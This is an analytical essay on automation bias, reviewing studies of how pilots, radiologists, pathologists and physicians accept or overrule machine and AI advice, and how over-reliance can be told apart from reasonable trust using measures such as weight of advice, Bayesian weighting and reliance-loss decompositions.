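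The original trial had also given the readers good reason to find an unmarked film reassuring. In each set of 60 cases in that trial, between six and 11 normal cases had no marks, compared with only one or two cancers. Relying on the absence of marks became dangerous in the new set, where 18 normal cases and nine cancers had none. Nobody told the readers that the software would miss so many cancers, and some did not notice. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought the marks had been more useful than in the trial, because there were fewer distracting ones.

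### Which readers the marks helped

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, went back to the original trial to find out whether its average result concealed gains and losses. They measured the difficulty of each cancer by the share of readers who missed it without the software. For each reader's ability, they used the unaided results to calculate:

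discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76 on a scale where 0 means recalling people at random and 1 means reading perfectly. The researchers then estimated how the probability of recalling a cancer changed with the software, for each combination of ability and difficulty.

With the software's marks, the 44 less discriminating readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, but the six most discriminating readers recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult ones. The software had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the difficult ones, so it was least useful where readers most needed help.

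This pattern is plausible, because the best readers make more correct decisions that a bad second opinion could overturn. But the larger effect rests on six people and about 90 decisions, and amounts to roughly 13 extra missed cancers. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing the results. Regression to the mean could also explain some of the effect. The six readers qualified as the best partly because they did well in the unaided session, and some of that was probably luck, so they might have done worse in another session even without the software. The researchers thought this unlikely to matter much, because readers' ability scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity. But with only 50 readers, a real correlation could easily fall short of significance.

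In a 2007 study of everyday use, Joshua Fenton and colleagues examined more than 429,000 mammograms from American centres. Patient Care Online's *Computer-Aided Reading of Mammograms Crashes* reports that specificity fell significantly after centres introduced CAD and that biopsies rose by 20%. Alberdi's readers, by contrast, recalled fewer healthy women when they had the software. The difference may come from the test set, or radiologists in a real clinic may be reluctant to dismiss a mark because of the consequences of missing a cancer.

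Fenton's results are better evidence about whether clinics should have bought the software than about automation bias. A radiologist may have recorded a false positive because she deferred to a mark, or because the mark led her to look closely at something ambiguous. Telling these apart would require unaided readings of the same films.

### One case at a time

The medical studies also help show whether automation bias depends on having too much to do. Parasuraman's participants caught nearly all the failures when they had only one task, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed the experiments and found automation bias in single tasks as well. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the machine's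 answer was hard to check.

Few of the studies in their review reported whether the effect was statistically significant compared with a control condition, which weakens the review too. Even so, it is evidence against the idea that a doctor with a single case and no interruptions will catch most of a machine's errors. Parasuraman's participants could check a gauge at a glance, but a radiologist has to read the whole film to confirm that an unmarked mammogram is clear, just as she would without the software.

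## Why do people accept a machine's wrong answer?

The simplest explanation of automation bias is that people are saving effort. Checking a machine's answer can take as long as doing the work without it, and if the machine is usually right, someone who skips the check usually loses nothing. Psychologists sometimes call people "cognitive misers", meaning that they spend no more thought on a decision than it seems to need.

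People may also defer because they think the machine's judgement is better than their own. Someone who believes this would defer even when checking is easy, while someone who is only saving effort would check. Others may treat the machine as a colleague who shares responsibility for the result, and so make less effort themselves. Psychologists call this social loafing when it happens in groups. In a 1989 experiment that Skitka cites, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. It is also possible that people intend to check but are looking at something else when the machine fails.

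Skitka looked for signs of these motives among the students who had the computer aid in her simulator experiment. After the session they rated statements about the aid, and she compared 39 students' ratings with their errors. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and more commission errors (0.66). Those who thought the aid made their responses more accurate also made more of both kinds of error (0.44 and 0.59). Students who gave higher estimates of the aid's failure rate made fewer errors, although Skitka mistakenly states the opposite in one sentence of her summary.

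These correlations support the explanations based on responsibility and superior ability about equally well, because with only 39 students the difference between 0.59 and 0.66 is too small to favor either one. The students also answered after the session, when someone who had followed the aid throughout might easily conclude that it had been in charge.

Distraction by another task fits this experiment less well. If the students had stopped watching the gauges to concentrate on the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than the unaided group, and they did not. But Parasuraman's participants caught nearly all the failures when they had no other task, which is strong evidence that competing tasks matter in at least some settings.

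Skitka also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which the second student helped monitor the screen while doing arithmetic. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. A second person should catch more failures, but people also tend to put in less effort when they share a task (social loafing), so the two effects may have cancelled out.

### Do people fail to look, or look and discount?

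Skitka tried to find out whether people who follow a wrong instruction miss the contrary evidence or discount it. She used written scenarios that showed readers both the instruction and the evidence, so that nobody could miss the evidence by not looking for it.

In one scenario, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine airliner. They hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down. The stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges varied independently between 50%, 80% and 90%, and the nearest airport was either close or far away. Skitka scored each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students showed almost no overall preference for the computer. Allowing for sampling error,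 students like these would follow the computer in 46% to 55% of such choices.

Individual students' scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33. Skitka took this to mean that some people systematically prefer gauges and others prefer computers, but those preferences may have been very mild. The two sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 choices, so a student who otherwise followed the more reliable source, but chose the computer whenever the two were equally reliable, would score exactly 0.33.

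Two more scenarios, about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor, also produced averages close to zero (−0.01 with 69 students and 0.04 with 61). Students instead tended to side with whichever source called for action over the one indicating that nothing was wrong. When the reactor's computer called for a shutdown, they leaned towards the computer by 0.36, and when the gauges did, they leaned towards the gauges by 0.38. In the car scenario this preference disappeared if stopping meant pulling over in a dangerous neighbourhood.

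In the simulator, the aid's wrong instructions told people to do something, while the instruments generally called for doing nothing. Some of the students who obeyed, and perhaps some of the pilots who shut down a healthy engine, may simply have preferred to act when in doubt. The same preference could make people accept a classifier's false flags, which usually call for action, but it can't explain omission errors.

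Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to look at other evidence. The scenarios show that her students did not generally trust computers over gauges. However, the students had to do little more than compare a source that was right 80% of the time with one that was right 50% of the time, and a radiologist has no such percentages beside each image. The students also had no alarm sounding and nothing to lose.

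It is harder to explain the professional pilots' response to the false engine fire as a simple failure to look. On the questionnaire afterwards, 67% recalled at least one confirming sign that had never appeared. They may have looked at the instruments and misread them because they expected a fire. Or they may never have looked, and later remembered what a real fire would have shown. Both would produce the same sincere false memory, so a questionnaire can't distinguish them, and a professional's assurance that she checked is weak evidence that she did.

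Researchers can better explain why people accept a machine's wrong answer by recording what they look at. In experiments published in 2012, Dietrich Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch had people supervise a simulated technical system with an aid that diagnosed faults, and recorded which readings they opened before accepting a diagnosis. Some people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. Others had opened them all but either discounted the contradiction or apparently didn't take it in.

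### How Parasuraman and Manzey join the explanations

Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a model centred on attention in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. A person's initial readiness to leave things to the machine depends on her attitudes and temperament, how reliable and consistent the machine is, and how much of the work it does. Whether she then checks less depends on the situation, especially on what else she has to do. If she does check less, her attention shifts away from the underlying evidence, and she either stops looking at it or looks without properly taking it in. This has no effect unless the machine is wrong, in which case she makes an error.

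In the model, saving effort, crediting the machine and sharing responsibility are reasons why attention shifts, so they no longer compete with distraction as explanations. The model also includes a feedback loop. A person becomes readier to rely on the machine each time it appears to work, and less ready each time she notices a failure. But a failure she doesn't notice feels like a success. If a classifier is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a doctor reads 50 cases a day, she meets an error about once a month, and if she misses it, the classifier will seem to her never to have been wrong.

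This helps explain why a machine's usual reliability matters so much, and why Parasuraman's participants caught far fewer failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it kept changing. But the model is hard to refute because it includes so many influences on attention, with no set strength for each, that it could fit either a rise or a fall in errors when people are busier.

### When the outcomes contradict the AI

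Feedback can correct people only if they recognise failures. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would recognise a useless classification if they saw the outcome of every case. In two online experiments, physicians decided whether to give an unproven drug to each of 60 imaginary patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians learned immediately after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

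In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, regardless of how the AI had classified them. The drug worked equally well whatever the classification, so the classification was useless for deciding whom to treat. The 105 physicians, who had an average of 13 years' professional experience, still let it influence whom they treated. Afterwards they rated its reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, where 3 was neutral. In the second experiment the drug had no effect on anyone, and the physicians did not realise this either.

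The physicians' own decisions could make the false classification look true. Suppose a physician treats 20 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 10 of the 30 others, and that in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recover. Then 16 of the "highly sensitive" patients recover, compared with 11 of the others. The "highly sensitive" patients seem to do better, but only because more of them received the drug. Comparing only the treated patients would reveal the same recovery rate in both groups.

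That comparison is less clear in practice because, with only 20 treated patients in one group and 10 in the other, the recovery rates would often differ by 15 percentage points or more through luck alone. A physician who began with some confidence in the AI could reasonably keep part of it after 60 patients, particularly as nobody had told her that the classification might be worthless. The experiments show that feedback from individual cases is a poor way to discover that a classifier doesn't work, but they don't show that the physicians ignored obvious evidence.

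It is also uncertain how much the AI contributed to this pattern. Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier version with members of the public, in which they did not attribute the classifications to an AI. The new experiments had no comparison group of physicians who received the same classifications from a human specialist or without a stated source. In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable were not detectably more influenced by it when deciding whom to treat. Vinas and colleagues suggest that automation bias may start the process, and that people then treat the patients they expect to benefit and mistake frequent recoveries for proof that the drug works. These later steps could follow from a wrong classification from any source.

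### Anchoring

A machine's answer can also influence someone who studies all the evidence. Anchoring is the tendency for a first figure to pull later estimates towards it, even if it is irrelevant. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

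Nobody thought the wheel's number was evidence about the United Nations, so anchoring, unlike automation bias, doesn't depend on relying on the source. A person may examine everything and still end up too close to the machine's figure. In practice the two are hard to separate, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) treats anchoring as one aspect of automation bias.

Researchers asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation. Counting the cells is accurate but slow, so pathologists normally judge by eye. The experts first estimated on their own and then, at least two weeks later, saw the same images with an AI's estimate. The AI was a working system, highly accurate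 on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

Researchers often measure the influence of advice like this:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of this measure that always falls between 0 and 1, and found an average of 0.51. In a separate statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44.

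Averaging two estimates is sensible if they are equally good and their errors are independent, so giving the AI's estimate about half the weight is not in itself a bias. The experts also gave less weight to the AI's poorer estimates, although these still influenced them.

The measure probably also exaggerates the AI's influence, because it counts any change as partial reliance. An expert who goes from 20% to 10% after the AI suggests 40% has moved away from the advice but still gets a weight of 0.25. People's estimates vary from one occasion to the next, and no group estimated twice without the AI, so we can't tell how much of the change was ordinary variation. The statistical model has a related weakness, because the AI and the expert judged the same image, and a more careful second look could bring the expert closer to the AI even if she ignored its advice.

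Changing when people see the AI's answer is a better test of anchoring. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, discusses a 2026 study of skin diagnosis in which clinicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its suggestion before judging for themselves. Anchoring would produce this result, but so would a desire to save effort, since someone who already has an answer has less reason to work one out.

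Deferring to an AI can improve decisions on average if the AI is good enough. Life.hu, a Hungarian news site, describes an American experiment in which 70 doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. Those who received the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who received it as a second opinion scored 82%, and those who used conventional sources scored 75%. The danger is in the cases the AI gets wrong, which an average score doesn't show separately.

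### Time pressure and the work of checking

Rosbach and colleagues also gave the experts a ten-second countdown on half the images, both with and without the AI. The experts gave the AI slightly more weight with the countdown (0.54) than without it (0.48). Rosbach and colleagues counted negative consultations by treating an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because one common genetic test needs at least that proportion of tumour cells.

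| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without the AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Average error in those negative consultations (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent, but it did make the resulting errors larger. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but each group had only 19 errors, which varied widely in size, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The denominator of the 7% includes all the cases in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, so the rate among experts who were right and then saw a wrong AI estimate must be higher. But some of the 38 changes might have happened without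 the AI.

The AI reduced the average error but may have made decisions at the 25% threshold slightly worse. When experts crossed the threshold to agree with the AI, they went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times. If the true figure is 24%, moving an estimate from 5% to 20% greatly improves it without changing the decision, whereas moving it from 24% to 26% adds little error but reverses the decision.

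Other evidence on pressure and workload is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied less. Doing other tasks at the same time made a large difference in Parasuraman's experiments, but interruptions and more complex tasks made none in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues. The kind of work may explain some of this difference, since a prescription is still on the screen after an interruption, unlike a brief signal on a gauge.

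Lyell and Coiera's review of single-task experiments suggested that people also accept more wrong answers when the answers are harder to verify. An expert can read the AI's figure at a glance but can't count the tumour cells in ten seconds, so a countdown limits checking much more than it limits reading the advice. People also accept wrong answers that are easy to check. Skitka's students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, even though they could have checked each one with a glance at the gauges or the map. An AI's explanation comes from the same system as its answer, so it isn't an independent check, though it may seem to offer an easy one. Life.hu describes a study of 111 novice medical students in which misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, and their confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right.

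Among the pathologists, more experienced people gave the AI less weight. In the statistical model, that weight was about 0.18 lower for experts with more than 15 years' experience than for those with less than five, but only two people were in the latter group. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also tended to rely on the AI less, while those who felt more confident with the AI's help relied on it more. This doesn't show that confidence caused the reliance, since agreeing with a second opinion can itself make people more confident.

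### Loss of practice

Someone who no longer practises a skill may be unable to check the machine, even with the time and motive to do so. Bainbridge predicted this for industrial operators in 1983, and studies of colonoscopy have begun to test it in medicine. During a colonoscopy, AI software can mark possible precancerous growths on the live video. Doctors who get used to the marks may find fewer growths without them.

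A Polish study examined 1,443 colonoscopies in which doctors worked without AI. According to Life.hu, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. If about half the colonoscopies took place in each period, a difference of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. But other things could have changed between the two periods, such as the patients' average risk or the doctors' workload, and the researchers could not prove that the AI was responsible. Doctors may also have chosen to use the AI only for some kinds of patients. We can't tell from the detection rates which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many growths the patients had.

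A Norwegian study from 2026 followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and found no marked change in how well they performed without AI. It covered more than three times as many procedures as the Polish study, so it was probably more likely to detect a fall as large as the Polish researchers reported. But 13 doctors are a small sample if some people lose skills faster than others, and the result can't rule out a decline after many more years with AI. Even so, it makes it unsafe to treat the Polish figures as a general effect of using AI.

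Even if the Polish decline was real, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had got used to a system that alerts them. Careful searching might return within days of losing the system, while lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing the same doctors repeatedly after switching the software off, especially if the doctors reviewed recorded procedures in which other specialists had already identified the growths. To find out whether either change makes doctors more likely to accept a wrong answer, researchers would also need to include recordings on which the AI had missed a growth or marked healthy tissue.

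## How can over-reliance be told apart from reasonable trust?

Suppose a classifier is right in 95% of cases, a doctor working alone is right in 80%, and she can't tell which cases the classifier gets wrong. Her best policy is to follow it every time. She will then be wrong in the 5% of cases where the classifier is wrong. Accepting a wrong classification therefore doesn't prove bias, even when the person's own judgement would have been right.

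Many experiments count every accepted wrong recommendation as over-reliance and every rejected right one as under-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this leads to contradictions. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a person accepts 85 of its right answers and eight of its ten wrong ones. She gets 87 cases right, three fewer than if she had accepted everything. Yet she has made eight errors of over-reliance and only five of under-reliance, which suggests that she should trust the AI less. Guo and colleagues cite several real experiments with this pattern, in which people did worse than the AI alone although most of their losses came from accepting its mistakes.

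### What the common measures count

The measures in use can make the same behaviour look very different. In an invented example, someone makes an initial decision on each of 100 cases, sees the machine's answer, and then makes a final decision. She never changes her answer when it matches the machine's.

| First judgement | Machine's answer | Final decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 65 |
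| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 |

She was right in 75 cases at first and in 86 at the end, and the machine was right in 85. The usual measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate: final decisions that match the machine | 89 of 100 (89%) |
| Acceptance of right advice | 80 of 85 (94%) |
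| Acceptance of wrong advice | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Negative consultations, as a share of all cases | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| Negative consultations, where she was right and the machine wrong | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Switches to the machine's answer after disagreeing with it | 19 of 30 (63%) |

A critic could correctly report that she accepts 60% of the machine's mistakes, and a vendor could correctly report that the machine misleads her in only 4% of cases.

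The agreement rate is the least informative of these figures, because she and the machine gave the same answer in 70 cases before she saw its output. Separate rates for right and wrong advice are better, but *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, points out that they have the same weakness. In five of the nine cases where she accepted wrong advice, she had already made the same mistake. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore measures appropriate reliance only in cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. That may leave out some harm, since a machine that confirms a wrong answer can stop someone from looking again.

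Negative consultations are actual changes for the worse, so counting them leaves out the 15 changes for the better. A rate calculated across all cases, such as the 7% that Rosbach and colleagues found among pathologists, would also fall if the AI made fewer mistakes, even if people deferred to it just as much.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of AI-assisted cancer risk estimates in which general practitioners moved about 54%. Neither figure is too high or too low in itself. If both sources are right on average and err independently, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is:

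best weight on the machine = person's error variance / (person's error variance + machine's error variance)

The variance is the average squared error. If the machine's errors are typically half as large as the person's, its variance is a quarter of the person's and the best weight on its estimate is 0.8, so someone who moves halfway towards that estimate is relying on it too little. If its errors are twice as large, the best weight is 0.2. Different behaviour can also produce the same average weight. Someone who copies half the machine's estimates and ignores the rest has an average of 0.5, as does someone who moves halfway every time.

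### Recording a first judgement

Most of these measures require a record of what the person thought before seeing the machine's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them had people decide before they saw the advice. Four showed the advice together with the case, including some that used both methods.

Without a first judgement, the researcher in the example would know that the person accepted nine of the machine's 15 wrong answers, but not that she would have got five of them wrong anyway. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) criticises earlier studies for inferring over-reliance from a single, AI-supported decision. Adding a separate group who work without the machine partly solves the problem. If similar people got ten of those 15 cases right unaided and she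 got six right with the machine, it seems to have caused her to get four more wrong. But this comparison shows only the net change. The machine may have changed four of her answers from right to wrong, or it may have changed seven from right to wrong and three from wrong to right.

Asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's answer creates a different problem, because it makes them study the case, a step that automation bias leads them to skip. They may also defend the answer they gave. Fogliato and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and either saw an AI's recommendation from the start or made their own prediction first. According to Guo and colleagues, the experimenters found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. That is mildly reassuring, although two groups can be equally accurate while relying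 on the AI to different degrees.

Another approach is to leave enough time between the two readings for people to forget the case. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients' chest X-rays with and without an AI's prediction and with and without the patient's clinical history. At least two weeks passed before a radiologist saw the same patient again. The radiologists' answers moved towards the AI's prediction in sessions that included it, but not in later sessions without it, which suggests that they had forgotten the prediction. Another 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it. That design makes it hard to separate the effect of the AI from that of a second look, though the researchers found no sign in their other groups that accuracy depended on the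 order of the conditions.

Even a complete record of someone's first and final judgements can't show how much they should have changed their judgement, because that requires a standard for combining their own first judgement with the AI's classification.

### How much weight the machine deserves

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, provides one way to tell over-reliance from reasonable trust. It is simplest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9.

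A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence should change the odds. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the condition is present, divided by the probability of seeing it if the condition is absent. If a classifier flags 90% of true cases and 10% of non-cases, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. A ratio below 1 is evidence against the condition, and a ratio of exactly 1 is no evidence at all. The rule for combining the machine's answer with one's own reading is:

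log posterior odds = log prior odds + *a* × log(machine's likelihood ratio) + *b* × log(own likelihood ratio)

The prior odds are the odds before either piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after both. The logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each source can have its own weight, *a* for the machine and *b* for the person's own reading. If the two sources err independently, the correct weights are *a* = *b* = 1, which means the person multiplies the prior odds by both ratios.

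Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. The machine classifies a patient as positive, with a likelihood ratio of 9. The doctor's own reading of the scan is negative, with a ratio of 0.25.

- If she weighs everything fully, the odds are 1/9 × 9 × 0.25 = 0.25, which is a probability of 20%.
- If she ignores her own reading (*b* = 0), the odds are 1/9 × 9 = 1, which is a probability of 50%.

If doctors should treat patients whose probability of disease is at least 30%, only the doctor who ignores her own reading treats this patient. She gives the machine's answer its correct weight but wrongly discards the other evidence. The mistake has to be fairly large to change the decision. With *a* = 1, she would treat the patient only if she gave her own reading less than about 61% of its proper weight.

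This patient's outcome can't show which doctor reasoned well. Of every 100 patients with the same evidence, 20 have the disease. In those 20 cases, it will look as if the doctor who ignored her own reading was right to trust the machine and the doctor who weighed everything was wrong to overrule it. Only a large number of similar cases can show that holding back was the better policy.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate weights like these from data, using a similar equation in which the weight on the person's own reading also applies to the prior odds. They define automation bias as giving the machine more weight than oneself, and automation neglect as the opposite. They estimate that radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own assessment a weight of 0.88, which is automation neglect. This definition is narrower than Mosier and Skitka's because the weights describe what people concluded,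 not whether they studied the evidence.

It can even be reasonable for a doctor not to read the scan herself. Suppose the machine's positive answer had a likelihood ratio of 90 instead of 9. The probability of disease would be 91% before she read the scan and 71% after a negative reading, so she would treat the patient either way. Reading the scan couldn't change her decision and would take time from other patients. With a ratio of 9, a negative reading lowers the probability from 50% to 20% and reverses the decision, so she ought to read the scan. Her choice depends on knowing the machine's true accuracy, and if she never reads the scans she will be slow to notice if that accuracy falls.

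### When the person and the machine make the same mistakes

A radiologist and a classifier often study the same image, so if one mistakes a harmless shadow for a tumour, the other may too. Giving each judgement a weight of 1 is then wrong, because it counts part of the evidence twice.

In the same example, 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The machine flags 90 of them and 90 of the 900 healthy patients. The doctor's reading is negative for 20% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones. If she and the machine err independently, her reading is negative for 18 of the 90 sick patients it flagged and 72 of the 90 healthy ones it flagged. So 18 of the 90 flagged patients with a negative reading are sick, which is the same 20% as before.

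Now suppose that she also misreads most of the shadows that the machine misreads. Her overall accuracy is the same as before, but her reading is negative for only 18, rather than 72, of the 90 healthy patients the machine flagged.

| Flagged by the machine | Sick | Healthy | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, her reading negative | 18 | 72 | 20% |
| Independent errors, her reading positive | 72 | 18 | 80% |
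| Shared errors, her reading negative | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| Shared errors, her reading positive | 72 | 72 | 50% |

If the doctor and the AI make the same errors, her reading of a flagged scan adds no information. A doctor who ignored her own reading would put the probability at 50%, which is correct here, although ignoring it would be a bias in a hospital where the errors were independent. A doctor who weighed both sources as if they were independent would be too sure when they agreed. When they disagreed, she would put the probability at 20% and leave the patient untreated, even though the true figure was well above the 30% at which she should treat.

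The correct method is to ask how informative the machine's answer is among cases the doctor has read the same way. Here, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 36 when her reading is negative but only 2.25 when it is positive. Few doctors could know such figures. Agarwal and colleagues call the failure to allow for them "signal dependence neglect". A model that included this neglect fitted their radiologists' answers better than the models without it.

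*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical model of when an AI harms the decisions of someone who treats overlapping evidence as independent. A person who combined evidence perfectly could not expect to do worse with extra information, because she could always ignore it. In the model, someone who double-counts shared evidence still benefits from an AI of any quality if little of its information duplicates hers. With more overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse and only a sufficiently strong one improves them. With a great deal of overlap, combining the two is never best, and she should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone. These results follow from assumptions about how people reason, not from observations of people at work, but they show that an accurate AI and a conscientious user can still make a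 poor combination.

### When an aid stops helping

A simpler question for an employer is whether people make better decisions with the aid than without it. If the machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the aid breaks even when:

(1 − *e*) × accuracy when the machine is right + *e* × accuracy when it is wrong = unaided accuracy

Suppose people get 90% of cases right when the machine is right, 40% when it is wrong, and 80% without it:

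(1 − *e*) × 0.90 + *e* × 0.40 = 0.80
0.90 − 0.50*e* = 0.80
*e* = 0.20

The aid helps if it is wrong in fewer than 20% of cases. The break-even point in Skitka's flight task was close to this, and the aid there failed less often than that and raised overall accuracy. If the aid is wrong in 5% of cases, people get 87.5% of cases right, even though they still fail in most of the cases where the aid fails.

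As in the flight task, the calculation assumes that people rely on the machine equally whatever its error rate. Unaided accuracy must also be measured on the same mix of cases. If the machine fails mainly on cases that people also find difficult, using their average unaided accuracy on easier cases will make the aid look worse than it is.

Unequal costs can move the break-even point a long way. In 1,000 cases with a machine that is wrong in 10%, and assuming people are right 80% of the time without it on both kinds of case, the aid prevents 90 errors where the machine is right and causes 40 where it is wrong. Accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. But if the prevented errors are false alarms and the new ones are missed cancers, each ten times as costly, the aid saves 90 units of harm and adds 400. In general, if each new error costs *k* times as much as a prevented one, the break-even point for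 these figures is:

*e* = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40*k*)

When *k* is 1 this gives 20% again, and when *k* is 10 it gives about 2.4%.

The harm from each kind of error also determines when a person should act on a probability. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, that is when the odds exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. The 30% threshold in the earlier example implies that a missed case is about 2.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. If it were ten times as harmful, the threshold would be about 9%. Both doctors would then treat the patient, and nobody could tell from their decisions that one had ignored the scan.

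### Relying too much, or on the wrong occasions

Raees and Papangelis found little agreement about how to measure appropriate reliance. Ten of their 22 studies used separate rates for following wrong advice and rejecting right advice. Another ten used a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, which exclude cases where the person and the machine agreed at first:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which she switches to the right answer when she was wrong and the machine was right. In the table of 100 cases it is 15 of 20, or 75%.
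- Relative self-reliance is the share in which she keeps her answer when she was right and the machine was wrong. There it is 6 of 10, or 60%.

Reporting both prevents someone from looking good by always deferring or never deferring. Someone who switched at random in 19 of the 30 disagreements would finish with about 16 right answers on average. The person in the example finished with 21, so she had some ability to recognise the machine's mistakes. But a score below 100% isn't necessarily her fault, since some mistakes may be impossible to recognise from the evidence she has.

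Guo and colleagues deal with this by comparing real people with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which someone chooses the AI's answer, and over-reliance as a higher share than the ideal decision-maker's. They then divide the lost performance into two parts:

reliance loss = (ideal score − best possible score at the person's level of reliance) / possible gain

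discrimination loss = (best possible score at that level − actual score) / possible gain

The possible gain is the ideal score minus the higher of the scores that the person and the AI get alone. In the 100 cases, an ideal decision-maker who always knew which answer was right would score 95, ten more than the AI, and would side with the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements. The real person sided with it in 19. Choosing the best 19 would have given her 94, but she scored 86. As fractions of the ten-point possible gain, her reliance loss is 0.1 and her discrimination loss is 0.8. Although she accepted 60% of the AI's wrong answers, by this standard she relied on it slightly too little, and her main problem was misjudging when to rely on it.

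Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help, and they suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that people did side with the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. A general warning to trust the AI less wouldn't help people recognise which answers to reject.

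In another reanalysed experiment, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their judgements, so participants had almost no opportunity to overrule the AI wisely.

This approach may give the ideal decision-maker too much knowledge. When every case is different, the data contain no identical cases from which to learn how often the AI is right. The main calculation in these reanalyses fitted the ideal choices to the actual answers, which exaggerates what anyone could have achieved. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases, but the ideal decision-maker still knew success rates that no participant had seen.

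It is also unclear how well these measures describe professionals. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, often people recruited online, and seven used a simulated AI.

### What a low override rate means

Few workplaces record what staff thought before they saw the machine's answer, so an employer often has only the override rate, the share of cases in which staff reject that answer. A 1% override rate could mean that reviewers approve classifications without looking, that they examine every case and find the classifier is nearly always right, or that they disagree more often but stay silent because an override means extra paperwork or blame if it turns out badly.

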